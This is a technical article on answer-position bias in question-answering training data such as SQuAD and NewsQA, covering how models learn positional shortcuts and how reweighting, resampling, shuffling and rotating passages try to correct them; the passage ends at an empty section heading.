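# Balancing answer positions in question-answering training data: what it fixes and what it does not

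## Background: how question-answering models point to answers, and where answers lie in the data

When most answers in a question-answering model's training data appear in the same part of their passages, the model can learn to select text from that part regardless of the question. Position balancing changes the data, or the weights of the examples, so that answers in different places count equally. The simplest setting for the problem is extractive question answering, where a model answers by marking a span of words in a given passage. The problem also occurs in document search and in language models that read long inputs.

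Take an invented passage:

> Captain Elias Roe built the lighthouse at Orrin Point in 1871. Storms damaged it twice. Marta Hale repaired the lamp after the second storm.

The answer to the question "Who repaired the lamp?" is "Marta Hale", which is words 16 and 17 of the 24-word passage. An extractive model can only answer with a piece of the passage. The passage opens with another name, so a rule that always took a name from the first sentence would wrongly return "Elias Roe".

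### Scores, probabilities and the training target

A 24-word passage contains 300 possible spans, since a span can start at any word and end at that word or any later one. Most neural models compute only a start score and an end score for each word, 48 scores in total, instead of scoring all 300 spans. *Look at the First Sentence* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2020) attributes the popularity of this design to its smaller prediction space, which grows only in proportion to the length of the passage, and to its turning the task into ordinary classification instead of generation from a large vocabulary.

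A function called softmax turns the start scores into probabilities that add up to one. If $u_i$ is the start score of word $i$ in a passage of $n$ words, then

$$p_{\text{start}}(i) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{u_j}}$$

and the end scores go through the same function separately. Suppose a half-trained model gives "Marta" a start score of 5, "Captain" a score of 4 and every other word 0. Then "Marta" gets a probability of 148.4 / (148.4 + 54.6 + 22), or 0.66, and "Captain" gets 0.24.

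Training compares these probabilities with the positions that a human annotator marked. For a correct start $s$ and a correct end $e$, the loss is the sum of two cross-entropies:

$$L = -\ln p_{\text{start}}(s) - \ln p_{\text{end}}(e)$$

In the example, the start half of the loss is 0.42. It would be 3.18 if all 24 words had equal scores, and it approaches zero as the probability of word 16 approaches one. Each training step adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss, here by raising the score of word 16 relative to the other words. At test time, the model returns the span with the highest product of start and end probabilities.

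The label for this example is the pair of numbers 16 and 17, and the words "Marta Hale" do not appear in the loss. A network would reach a low loss by matching "repaired the lamp" in the question with the same words in the passage. It would also reach a low loss by always scoring the sixteenth word highest, as long as the training answers kept starting there. Ko and colleagues expected models that generate their answers as text, or that score whole phrases, to be less prone to this reliance on position, but they left testing this to later work.

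A network can use position in this way only if it has some record of where each word is. BERT, the pretrained language model in many of the experiments on this problem, processes all the words of its input at once, so without position embeddings it could not tell a sentence from a scrambled copy. BERT's embeddings are absolute, meaning that each of its 512 input slots has its own list of numbers, which the network adds to the numbers representing the word in that slot. The word in slot 16 therefore gets the same position embedding whatever surrounds it. XLNet, a slightly later model, uses relative encodings, in which the influence of one word on another depends partly on the distance between them. This makes a rule such as "pick the sixteenth word" less direct to learn, though presumably still possible, since the model could use a word's distance from the start of the input.

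### Exact match and F1

The two usual measures of an extracted answer come from *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Exact match is the percentage of predictions identical to a reference answer. F1 measures word overlap and gives partial credit. Both ignore punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the".

Suppose the model returns "Marta Hale repaired". Exact match is 0. Two of the three predicted words are correct, so precision is 2/3; both reference words appear, so recall is 1. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

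$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \tfrac{2}{3} \times 1}{\tfrac{2}{3} + 1} = 0.8$$

or 80 on the usual scale from 0 to 100. Where a question has several reference answers the best match counts, and the score for a dataset is the average over its questions. "Elias Roe" would get 0 on both measures. A slip at the edge of the right span therefore costs a little F1, while a span from the wrong sentence usually costs nearly all of it, and this makes F1 a fairly good detector of models that point to the wrong place.

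People do not reach 100 on these measures either. On SQuAD's test questions Rajpurkar and colleagues put human performance at 77.0 exact match and 86.8 F1, and most of the disagreement concerned inessential words at the edges of an answer. Trischler, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *NewsQA*, measured only 46.5 and 69.4 on their own dataset of news articles. They illustrate the difficulty with "1996" and "in 1996", two equally correct answers, and give the pair an F1 of 0.5. (By the formula above it is 0.67.)

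### Three datasets and how people wrote their questions

SQuAD contains 107,785 questions on paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. Paid crowdworkers read a paragraph, wrote up to five questions about it and highlighted the answer to each. They were urged to use their own words and could not copy and paste, but they had the text in view as they wrote.

To build NewsQA, Trischler and colleagues showed questioners only the headline and summary points of a CNN article. A second group of workers then marked the answers in the full text, and a third group chose among the candidate answers when the second group disagreed. The dataset has 119,633 questions on 12,744 articles. Some questions have no answer in the article because the questioners could not read it.

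The difference in method had a measurable effect. Trischler and colleagues tried a crude rule that picks the sentence sharing the most words with the question, giving rare words more weight. It found the sentence with the answer for 79.4% of SQuAD's development questions and 35.4% of NewsQA's. NewsQA's longer articles explain part of the gap. When the researchers lengthened the SQuAD passages by joining neighbouring ones, the rule did worse, but still much better than on NewsQA.

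Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues built *Natural Questions* from real, anonymised queries to the Google search engine. They gave each query to an annotator with a Wikipedia page from the top five results. The annotator marked a long answer, typically a paragraph, and a short one, or recorded that the page had none. The public release has 307,373 training examples and 7,830 development examples.

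Experiments on answer position often use edited versions of these datasets, and the editing can change where the answers fall. Ko and colleagues took NewsQA and NaturalQuestions in the form prepared for the *MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (2019), a competition that tested extractive models on data unlike their training data. They cut each NewsQA passage to under 300 words and dropped the questions whose answers were in the removed text. For NaturalQuestions, they trained on the first occurrence of the answer in the passage. These common and sensible choices both favour early answers, so some of the skew in a training set may come from its preparation rather than from its authors.

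### Where the answers lie

SQuAD has the clearest published counts of answer positions. Ko and colleagues grouped the training answers in version 1.1 by which sentence of the passage contains them, and the counts fall steadily from the first sentence to the fourth.

| Sentence with the answer | Training answers | Share of all 87,599 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 28,263 | 32.3% |
| Second | 20,593 | 23.5% |
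| Third | 15,567 | 17.8% |
| Fourth | 10,379 | 11.8% |
| Fifth or later | 12,610 | 14.4% |

The five groups leave out 187 answers. The development set, which researchers use to evaluate a trained model, is skewed similarly, with 3,637 of its 10,570 answers (34.4%) in the first sentence.

Passage length explains part of this slope. Every passage has a first sentence but many have no sixth, so early sentences would contain more answers even if workers chose their facts at random. Workers were not told to favor early answers. The rest of the slope may come from how they worked, since they had about four minutes per paragraph and presumably read from the top, or from Wikipedia writers' tendency to put the main point first.

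*Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025), a study of document search, used SQuAD v2, a later version of SQuAD that adds questions without an answer in the passage. With those removed, 92,749 questions remain. The answer starts within the first 100 characters for 21,220 of them, and each of the next four blocks of 100 characters holds fewer: 16,527, 13,667, 11,514 and 10,089. The last group holds 20,384 answers, almost as many as the first, but it runs from character 500 to character 3,120, so it averages fewer than 800 answers per 100 characters. The distribution has a long tail, meaning that many answers start late but few start at any particular late position. A balancing method that needs many examples at each position will therefore run short of them far from the start.

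The logistic regression model introduced with SQuAD made some use of position. Its many features included the number of words to the left and right of a candidate answer within its sentence, which steered it towards common answer lengths and positions. Removing this group of features lowered F1 on the development set only slightly, from 51.0 to 50.5.

A model that exploits this kind of skew scores no worse on the standard evaluation, because the development answers share the skew. SQuAD's natural skew is also far milder than that of the training sets researchers skew on purpose, in which every answer lies in the same sentence position, such as the first. BERT loses more than half its F1 when trained only on examples with answers in the first sentence.

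### Shortcuts, absolute position and relative position

A shortcut is a rule that gives the right answer on many training examples without the reading that the task should require. *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa, 2022) defines a fixed test for each shortcut, so that the examples it solves can be counted. The test divides a dataset into shortcut examples, where the shortcut leads to the right answer, and anti-shortcut examples, where it does not. Earlier work had often identified shortcut examples by training a model on part of the input, such as the answer options without the passage, and checking which examples it could still solve, but that division changes with the model and the random seed.

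Their positional shortcut is to look for the answer in the first sentence. By that test, SQuAD's development set has 3,637 shortcut examples and 6,933 anti-shortcut examples. Each example is labelled separately for each shortcut, so the same question can have both labels. The lighthouse question is an anti-shortcut example for position because its answer is in the third sentence. It is a shortcut example for word matching, which looks in the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question, because "repaired the lamp" appears word for word beside the answer. It is an anti-shortcut example for type matching, which takes the only phrase of the right kind, because the passage names two people. A correct answer on a shortcut example is weak evidence that the model read the passage, since the rule alone would have produced it, so the studies of positional shortcuts report the two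 groups separately.

An answer's position can be absolute or relative. Its absolute position is its place counted from the start of the passage, in characters, words or sentences. The unit can change which group an answer falls into. For example, "Marta Hale" is in the last sentence of its passage but starts after 88 characters, which puts it in the earliest of the character groups above. An answer's relative position is the signed distance in words from the answer to the nearest passage word that also occurs in the question. For "Marta Hale" this is +1, because "repaired" comes right after it.

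Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Look to the Right*, found that relative positions are also skewed, clustering around zero in SQuAD, NewsQA, NaturalQuestions and TriviaQA. Of the 79,713 SQuAD training answers with a single, well-defined relative position, 21,266 contain a word from the question and another 30,003 are directly beside one, for a total of 64%. Spreading answers evenly over the sentences of a passage would not by itself change this, since an answer can move to the end of a passage along with its neighbouring words.

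The order of the options in a multiple-choice question is a different problem. In datasets such as RACE and ReClor, which Shinoda and colleagues used alongside SQuAD to compare shortcuts, the model reads a passage, a question and usually four candidate answers, and outputs a probability for each candidate. Such a model might come to favour the first option, but that preference is unrelated to where the evidence is in the passage. It is also easier to treat, because shuffling the options leaves most questions intact, whereas shuffling the sentences of a passage can damage the text. For example, moving "Storms damaged it twice" to the start of the lighthouse passage leaves "it" with nothing to refer to.

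## How a model learns position instead of content

To measure how much a model learns to rely on answer position, Ko and colleagues kept only the SQuAD training examples whose answer was in the first sentence of the passage. This left 28,263 examples, with their questions and full passages unchanged. The researchers did not change the development set, where two thirds of the answers are in later sentences.

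### Training only on first-sentence answers

The skewed set was used to train BERT, XLNet and BiDAF, an older model built on recurrent networks, which process a passage word by word. The skewed set is only a third of SQuAD, and training on less data lowers scores by itself, so each model was also trained on a random sample of the same size. The table gives F1 on the full development set.

| Training examples | BiDAF | BERT | XLNet |
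|---|---|---|---|
| All of SQuAD | 76.46 | 88.63 | 89.24 |
| 28,263 at random | 70.52 | 85.06 | 88.32 |
| 28,263 with first-sentence answers | 27.92 | 37.48 | 45.27 |

For BERT, throwing away two thirds of the data at random cost 3.57 points. Throwing away the two thirds with later answers cost 51.15.

The loss was almost entirely on later answers. BERT scored 85.81 on the 3,637 development questions with an answer in the first sentence and 12.12 on the other 6,933. BiDAF scored 72.91 and 4.34, and XLNet 87.24 and 16.77. (XLNet's two figures average to about 41.0, not the published 45.27, so at least one of the three is presumably wrong. The gap between the groups is far too large for this to matter.)

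BERT's overall score of 37.48 therefore depends heavily on how many of the test set's answers are in the first sentence. First-sentence answers contribute 29.5 of those points. If only one answer in ten were in the first sentence, the same model would score about 19.5.

A rule based on position alone could not reach 85.81, because the model still has to choose the right few words within the first sentence, which depend on the question. So BERT did learn to match questions to text, but it applied this skill almost only where training answers had been. The failure is less complete than it looks from the overall score, which helps explain why fairly small changes to the training can repair so much of it.

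BERT trained on all of SQuAD scored 88.68 on first-sentence answers and 88.61 on the rest, so later answers are not harder in themselves. The similar scores also limit what we can conclude from the experiment about ordinary SQuAD models. The full training set favours the first sentence, but its 59,149 answers in later sentences were enough to leave no visible gap at the sentence level. Ko and colleagues chose the extreme case deliberately. They argued that reading ability should not depend on where answers happen to be, because the texts a model is used on may not follow the distribution of its training set.

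The usual way to check a model already in use for shortcuts is to test it on a second dataset, but this may not be a good check. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, found that SQuAD was still the default training set for most of the popular question-answering models on Hugging Face. They ranked a selection of models by accuracy on other datasets and, separately, by reliance on five known shortcuts. Sentence position was not one of the five, though the distance between the answer and the question's words was. Accuracy on NaturalQuestions had a rank correlation of only 0.09 with the shortcut ranking, where 1 would mean full agreement, compared with 0.70 for accuracy on SQuAD's own development set. If position behaves like the other shortcuts, dividing one test set by answer position, as Ko and colleagues did, is a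 safer check than adding another dataset.

### Other sentences and other datasets

The first sentence of a Wikipedia paragraph is special, so the effect might have depended on the answers being there. Ko and colleagues repeated the training with answers only in the second, third or fourth sentence, and with answers in the fifth or later. They again tested all models on the full development set, and the figures are F1 scores.

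| Training answers | Examples | BiDAF | BERT | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 28,263 | 27.92 | 37.48 | 45.27 |
| Second sentence | 20,593 | 25.74 | 43.14 | 55.01 |
| Third sentence | 15,567 | 19.04 | 52.89 | 54.56 |
| Fourth sentence | 10,379 | 16.50 | 58.01 | 58.74 |
| Fifth or later | 12,610 | 19.65 | 66.69 | 66.67 |

Every skewed set lowered BERT's score, but the drop was smaller the later the training answers appeared, even though the last two sets have less than half as many examples as the first. Ko and colleagues attribute this to sentence boundaries being blurred later in the passage. A first sentence always starts at word 1, but a fourth sentence may start at word 50 in one passage and word 90 in another, so the word positions of its answers vary more. The last set also combines answers from several sentence positions. Answers in those positions are a small share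 of the development set, so most of the 66.69 score must come from answers in sentences where no training answer had appeared. The shortcut thus seems to be stronger when the training data fix the answer's position more precisely.

BiDAF does not fit this pattern and stays below 28 throughout. It lacks BERT's pretraining on large amounts of text, so the smaller training sets probably hurt its performance more. Ko and colleagues did not train it on random samples of the same sizes, so the effect of set size is hard to separate from the effect of answer position.

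The experiments on NewsQA and NaturalQuestions each used two skewed training sets, one with only first-sentence answers and one with only later answers. The sets had 17,000 examples for NewsQA and 40,000 for NaturalQuestions. BERT scored 69.94 F1 when trained on all of NewsQA, 27.99 with only first-sentence answers and 56.15 with only later answers. On NaturalQuestions, it scored 78.79 with the full set, 56.79 with only first-sentence answers and 49.59 with only later answers. Training on later answers may have done worse there because many of the development answers are in first sentences. Part of each drop comes from the skewed sets being smaller than the full set. On SQuAD, the smaller size accounted for under 4 points of BERT's drop, and most of the drops here are several times larger than that.

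### A milder skew: front and back halves

Real training sets seldom have all their answers in one sentence. In *Extending the Scope of Out-of-Domain*, Lyu, Foster and Graham (2022) used a less extreme division, splitting the training answers of SQuAD and NewsQA at the median start position so that each half still covered a range of positions. They did this separately for positions counted in characters, words and sentences. The sentence count starts at zero, so SQuAD's median of 1 is the second sentence.

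| Dataset and unit | Median start | Average in front group | Average in back group |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, characters | 262 | 116.25 | 524.15 |
| SQuAD, words | 46 | 19.34 | 93.09 |
| SQuAD, sentences | 1 | 0.40 | 3.28 |
| NewsQA, characters | 358 | 145.24 | 1,230.24 |
| NewsQA, words | 67 | 28.04 | 234.74 |
| NewsQA, sentences | 2 | 0.63 | 9.89 |

They then trained BERT on samples of 500 to 25,000 examples, in steps of 500, from one group or the other, and tested each model on front and back answers. For each sample size, they divided the front-trained model's score by the back-trained model's score. A ratio of 1 would mean that the choice of training group made no difference.

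The front-trained models did much better on front answers and the back-trained models much better on back answers, in both datasets and for all three units. More data did not remove the difference. The same study also split the examples by passage length and by question length. For those splits, the ratios settled at 1 as the samples grew, so a model trained on short passages caught up on long ones.

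The effect was stronger when answers were grouped by character or word position than by sentence position, possibly because sentences are a coarser measure. In SQuAD, the front group by sentence includes every answer in the first two sentences, however long they are. Its answers start after 158 characters on average, compared with 116 for the front group by character.

In NewsQA, the halves also differ in question type and answer length. When the data is split by character position, questions about people make up 37.2% of the front group and 23.0% of the back group, and the average answer is 3.28 words long in front and 4.75 at the back. Lyu and colleagues found that models also transfer poorly between question types and between short and long answers, so these factors may explain part of the NewsQA performance difference. SQuAD is a cleaner case because the shares of the five question types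 differ by less than 1.4 percentage points between its halves, and answer length hardly differs.

### Position inside the network

BERT's base version passes every word through twelve layers. Each layer replaces the word's list of numbers with a new list, called the hidden state, that mixes in information from the other words. Ko and colleagues wanted to know how much of the original word survives at each place in the passage. Their measure was the cosine similarity between the embedding $e_i$ of word $i$, which is the list that represents the word before the first layer, and its hidden state $h_i^{(l)}$ after layer $l$:

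$$c_i^{(l)} = \frac{e_i \cdot h_i^{(l)}}{\lVert e_i \rVert \, \lVert h_i^{(l)} \rVert}$$

The value is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96. Ko and colleagues averaged this value at each position over the passages of the development set for three models: BERT trained on first-sentence answers, BERT trained on all of SQuAD, and BERT before any training on questions.

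In the last layer, the first-sentence model had higher similarities at the start of the passage than the fully trained model, and its similarities dropped after the first few words. This unevenness grew from layer to layer.

Ko and colleagues then compared these similarities with the model's output. They ranked the words in each passage by start score and by similarity, and used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how closely the two rankings agreed. The rankings agreed much more closely in the first-sentence model than in the fully trained one, especially in the last few layers, and the end scores showed the same pattern. They concluded that the first-sentence model's predictions rely heavily on information from the first few words.

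The measurements do not quite support that conclusion. In the skewed model, both the scores and the similarities are high at the front, so they would correlate even if neither influenced the other. A hidden state can also encode a word's identity in a different direction from the word's embedding, and cosine similarity would miss it.

Changing the training gives better evidence about cause, and it suggests that the uneven similarities result from the shortcut rather than cause it. Ko and colleagues added a penalty that pushed the last layer to keep an equal amount of word information at all positions, but F1 rose only from 37.48 to 39.96. Learned-mixin, a method that supplies the positional pattern through a separate bias model during training, evened out the similarities and raised F1 to 81.64.

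### Why position is so easy to learn

Lyu and colleagues suspect the position embeddings, while Ko and colleagues suspect the output, since the model has to predict a position. Each probably contributes, but neither seems necessary. BiDAF scored lowest of the three models even though it has no position embeddings, and the problem also occurs in models that do not predict positions. *Technical Report* (2023) found it in models that label each word of a text, for instance as a noun or as part of a person's name, when a word appeared in a position where its label had been rare in training. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) found that document-search models work best when the evidence is near the position emphasised in their training, and that this holds even for a model without explicit position encoding.

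What these cases share is a correlation between place and label, and the training procedure itself favours such a correlation. The derivative of the start loss with respect to the score $u_i$ of word $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{start}}}{\partial u_i} = p_{\text{start}}(i) - y_i$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for the correct start word and 0 for all others. Training moves each score in the opposite direction to its derivative. In the half-trained lighthouse example, the derivative is 0.66 − 1 = −0.34 for "Marta" and 0.24 for "Captain", so a training step raises the first score and lowers the second.

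Now suppose that every passage has 150 words, that the answers start equally often at each of the first 25, and that the untrained model gives all words the same probability. A word after the 25th has a derivative of 1/150, or 0.007, in every example, so training always lowers its score. A word among the first 25 has an average derivative of 1/150 − 1/25, or −0.033, so on average its score goes up. These pushes agree from one example to the next, and BERT can satisfy them by adjusting position embeddings that all the examples share. Matching the question to the passage would also lower the loss each time, but for that the network must learn to compare two pieces of text that are different in every example. (The real case is slightly less tidy, because the question comes before the passage in BERT's input and its length shifts the slots by a few places.)

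A side experiment by Ko and colleagues fits this account. They cut every training passage down to its first sentence, so the answers were still all in the first sentence, but there were no later words whose scores training could lower. Tested on complete passages, BERT reached 81.18 F1, compared with 37.48 when the training passages were left whole. BiDAF reached 63.21 and XLNet 82.84. So BERT could find answers in later sentences without training on any such answers, provided that training had not taught it to avoid those sentences. Shuffling the sentences of the training passages also recovered most of the loss.

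Shinoda and colleagues tested which shortcut models learn when several work equally well. They trained models only on examples that any of three shortcuts could solve: looking in the first sentence, word matching or type matching. In the lighthouse passage, "When did Captain Elias Roe build the lighthouse?" would be such an example, because its answer, 1871, is in the first sentence, beside the longest run of words shared with the question, and is the only date. The researchers then tested the models on examples where the shortcuts did not all give the same answer, and found that the models had mostly learned position.

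The shape of the loss may partly explain why models learn position instead of content. The loss can be pictured as a landscape where each setting of the network's weights is a location, the loss is its height, and training moves downhill. Shinoda and colleagues found that the more readily models learn a shortcut, the deeper and flatter the landscape is around the solution that uses it. Deeper means the shortcut reaches a lower loss, and flatter means many neighbouring settings work nearly as well, which makes the region easier for training to reach and harder to leave. This evidence is suggestive, but a plot can show only a few of the roughly 110 million directions in which BERT's weights can vary.

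Shinoda and colleagues also compared shortcuts from the viewpoint of information theory, where description length is a standard measure of how easy a task is. Imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the questions and passages, while only the sender has the answers. The sender transmits a first batch of answers in a plain code. Both then train the same model on that batch and use its probabilities to encode the next batch more cheaply, and so on to the end. An answer to which the model gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, so the whole set costs

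$$\text{description length} = \sum_{i} -\log_2 p_{\text{earlier}}(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is a question with its passage, $y_i$ the answer's position, and $p_{\text{earlier}}$ the probability from the model trained on the earlier batches. An answer costs 3 bits while the model gives it a probability of one in eight, and only 1 bit once the probability has risen to a half, so a rule that the model picks up after a few examples makes all the remaining ones cheap.

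Shinoda and colleagues found that the task tends to be easier in this information-theoretic sense when the shortcut that models prefer is available. For some models and datasets, though, the task may be easier with a different shortcut.

Learning an easy rule can also hinder a model from learning a harder one later. In *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built two synthetic datasets that mark which questions a shortcut can solve. Models learned those questions earlier than the challenging ones, and a high share of them in the training set hindered more sophisticated reasoning later in training. The shortcuts were matching rules, so the result applies to position only by analogy, but the derivative above suggests why it should carry over. Once a shortcut has brought the probability of the right answer close to 1, $p_{\text{start}}(i)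 - y_i$ is close to zero for every word, and the example barely changes the model. Only examples that the shortcut gets wrong still produce a large correction. Shinoda and colleagues found that countering a position shortcut took a smaller share of such examples than countering shortcuts that are harder to learn.

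## Ways to equalise answer positions, and what each costs

Some balancing methods change which examples the model trains on, or how much each one counts, without altering the passages. Others edit the passages to move the answers, or add questions about neglected parts of the text. In SQuAD's training data, the five groups that Ko and colleagues counted hold 87,412 answers, from 28,263 in the first sentence down to 10,379 in the fourth. The calculations below use these counts for illustration and do not come from a published study.

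### Discarding, repeating and weighting examples

The simplest method is to throw away examples at random until every group is as small as the smallest. With $K$ groups of $n_g$ examples each, this leaves

$$K \times \min_g n_g = 5 \times 10{,}379 = 51{,}895$$

examples, or 59% of the total. The text of these examples is unchanged, but nearly two thirds of the first-sentence examples are gone, and there was nothing wrong with them. For SQuAD the loss is probably affordable. BERT lost only 3.57 F1 points when Ko and colleagues trained it on a random third of the data, and this set is much larger than that.

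Discarding examples can also unintentionally shrink another group in the data. *Waterbirds*, a collection of bird photographs, has many land birds, but few of them are pictured over water. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024), cutting the land birds by a factor of 3.31 to match the number of water birds also removed most of the photographs of land birds over water, and accuracy on the worst group fell. Something similar could happen in NewsQA, where questions about people are more common in the front half. Discarding front answers would remove a disproportionate number of these questions.

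Repeating examples from the smaller groups balances the data without discarding any. Repeating them until every SQuAD group is as large as the largest gives 5 × 28,263 = 141,315 examples per pass, which makes each pass about 62% longer. An example with its answer in the fourth sentence then appears 2.7 times per pass on average. The copies contain no new information, so the model may memorise them. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* reports that repetition and weighting both eventually led to a collapse in worst-group accuracy on two strongly imbalanced datasets, one of celebrity portraits and one of online comments. The researchers attribute this to overfitting to the few examples that recurred most. SQuAD's imbalance is milder, so a factor of 2.7 may do little harm.

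The strength of the correction can also be adjusted. In *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026), a study of image classifiers, an exponent controls how strongly sampling favours rare groups. Worst-group accuracy peaked at an exponent of about 1.8 on one dataset and 1.2 on two others, and very high values tended to make training unstable.

Weighting the loss has the same aim as repetition without the copies. If $L_i$ is the loss on example $i$ and $g(i)$ its position group, training minimises

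$$L_{\text{balanced}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_{g(i)} L_i, \qquad w_g = \frac{N}{K\,n_g}$$

where $N$ is the total number of examples. Each group then has a total weight of $N/K$, which is 17,482 for SQuAD.

| Sentence with the answer | Examples | Share kept if discarding | Average copies if repeating | Weight in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 28,263 | 36.7% | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Second | 20,593 | 50.4% | 1.37 | 0.85 |
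| Third | 15,567 | 66.7% | 1.82 | 1.12 |
| Fourth | 10,379 | 100% | 2.72 | 1.68 |
| Fifth or later | 12,610 | 82.3% | 2.24 | 1.39 |

Unequal weights have a statistical price, because a weighted average depends more on the luck of a few heavy examples. The effective sample size expresses this as the number of equally weighted examples that would give an equally noisy average, assuming that the loss varies about as much in every group:

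$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_{g(i)}\right)^2}{\sum_i w_{g(i)}^2} = \frac{K^2}{\sum_g 1/n_g} = \frac{25}{0.00032383} \approx 77{,}200$$

So weighting retains the equivalent of 88% of SQuAD, compared with 59% for discarding.

That advantage may not hold in a neural network. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) tested weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a clear effect early in training, but after enough passes through the data, most weighted models were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found that the effect also faded on photographs of cats and dogs, in experiments of up to 500 passes.

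One possible reason is that, in the derivative of the loss, a weight multiplies $p_{\text{start}}(i) - y_i$, which is already close to zero for examples that the model fits well. Penalising large network parameters (L2 regularisation) restored some of the weights' effect in the 2018 experiments, but dropout, another common safeguard against overfitting, did not. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), batch normalisation also partly helps, but how much depends on settings unrelated to the weights.

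Fading is probably less of a problem for the question-answering models here, because Ko and colleagues trained BERT and XLNet for only two passes through the data, though they trained BiDAF for thirty.

Model size also affects how well weighting and discarding examples work. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), larger image classifiers made more errors on the worst group when trained with weights, but fewer when trained on data with some examples discarded. On the celebrity portraits, the worst-group error was 15.1% for a large model trained on the reduced data and 25.6% for a small model trained with weights, although their average error was almost the same.

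Against this, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, found that discarding and weighting both matched more elaborate methods, trained faster and added no settings to tune. They also found that group labels mattered most for choosing which trained model to keep. This may be part of the reconciliation, since someone who watches the worst group's score can stop before the weights lose their effect. For SQuAD that would mean scoring the development set separately for each answer sentence. (The names are a nuisance in this literature. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a library for testing robustness to changes in where data come from, uses "re-sampling" for discarding alone, while elsewhere the word can also mean repetition.)

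These studies classify whole images or comments, and a model that picks a span out of a passage may behave differently.

### What equal counts remove

Imagine a predictor that cannot read but knows the share $p_g$ of answers in each group. Its average uncertainty about the group of the next answer is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_{g} p_g \log_2 p_g$$

measured in bits. A predictor that knows nothing would give each of the five groups a probability of one fifth, which costs $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits per answer. Knowing the frequencies therefore gains

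$$G = \log_2 K - H$$

For the natural SQuAD counts, $H$ is 2.23 bits, so the gain is about 0.09 bits, or 4% of the maximum. When all answers are in the first sentence, $H$ is zero and the gain is the full 2.32 bits. After balancing, the frequencies are equal and the gain is zero.

By this measure, natural SQuAD has little sentence-level skew to remove, which is consistent with the fully trained BERT's nearly identical F1 on first-sentence and later answers. Balancing SQuAD by sentence should therefore bring a small benefit at best. But $G$ measures skew only across the groups used to compute it. A predictor that used exact word positions might gain more, and cues such as closeness to the question's words can remain even when the groups are equally frequent.

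None of the three methods can balance positions in the extreme case where every answer is in the first sentence. The other groups have no examples to keep or repeat, and calculating their weights would require dividing by zero. Balancing the data then requires moving answers or adding examples with answers in other positions.

### Reordering the text

A program can shuffle a passage by splitting it into sentences and joining them in random order. The answer's words stay the same but its start position changes, so the program must correct the label. *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* (2020) did this by searching for the answer text in the shuffled passage. If the answer occurs twice, a search that stops at the first match may label the wrong place, and the labels will favour early positions again. Tracking the original answer sentence avoids this problem.

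Within a passage of $n$ sentences, shuffling makes every place equally likely for the answer. It does not equalise the sentence counts of a whole dataset. If a share $q_n$ of the examples has passages of $n$ sentences, the share of answers that end up in sentence $k$ is

$$P(k) = \sum_{n \geq k} \frac{q_n}{n}$$

which can only fall or stay level as $k$ increases. With half the examples on two-sentence passages and half on four-sentence ones, 37.5% of the answers would land in each of the first two sentences and 12.5% in each of the last two.

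The damage is to the meaning of the text. Suppose the lighthouse passage keeps its first sentence but swaps the other two:

> Captain Elias Roe built the lighthouse at Orrin Point in 1871. Marta Hale repaired the lamp after the second storm. Storms damaged it twice.

"It" now seems to mean the lamp, and the storms seem to come after the repair. "Who repaired the lamp?" still has a clear answer, but "Who built the thing that storms damaged twice?" no longer does, because the reader must connect "it" to the lighthouse and the lighthouse to Roe. The label would still be "Elias Roe", so training would reward the model for an answer that the text no longer properly supports. Ko and colleagues rejected shuffling partly because they did not expect a model to learn reasoning across several sentences from corrupted passages.

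How much shuffling sentences hurts a model depends on the questions. In *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019) shuffled sentences only at test time. A BERT model lost 1.3% of its F1 on SQuAD but 15.6% on HotpotQA, where questions combine facts from different paragraphs. So shuffling is fairly safe on a dataset like SQuAD, where most answers depend on one sentence, but a poor choice for questions that need a chain of facts.

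A gentler edit is to rotate the passage. Hofstätter, Lipani and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating the Position Bias of Transformer Models in Passage Re-Ranking*, worked with models that reorder search results, and trained some of them on *MS MARCO*, a large collection of search questions and web passages whose answers cluster near the start. For each passage $p$ of $n$ words they drew a random number $r$ from 1 to $n$ and exchanged the two parts on either side of the cut:

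$$\tilde{p} = [\,p_r, \dots, p_n,\; p_1, \dots, p_{r-1}\,]$$

With $r = 12$, the lighthouse passage would start at "Storms damaged it twice", and "Marta" would move from word 16 to word 5. Over all 24 cuts, "Marta" appears once at each position. Rotation joins the text wrongly at only one point, but it can separate a pronoun from its noun or put the end of a story before its beginning.

The cut may also fall inside the answer. At $r = 17$, the passage begins with "Hale" and ends with "Marta". This hardly affects a search model, because its training label applies to the whole passage, but it makes the example useless for a model that must mark one continuous span. Of the $n$ possible cuts, $m - 1$ split an answer of $m$ words. Rotating only at sentence boundaries would prevent this. Hofstätter and colleagues tried it in a pilot study but abandoned it, because many web passages in MS MARCO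 have no punctuation and the answer positions were not evenly distributed. It should work better on Wikipedia paragraphs.

### Cutting and padding passages

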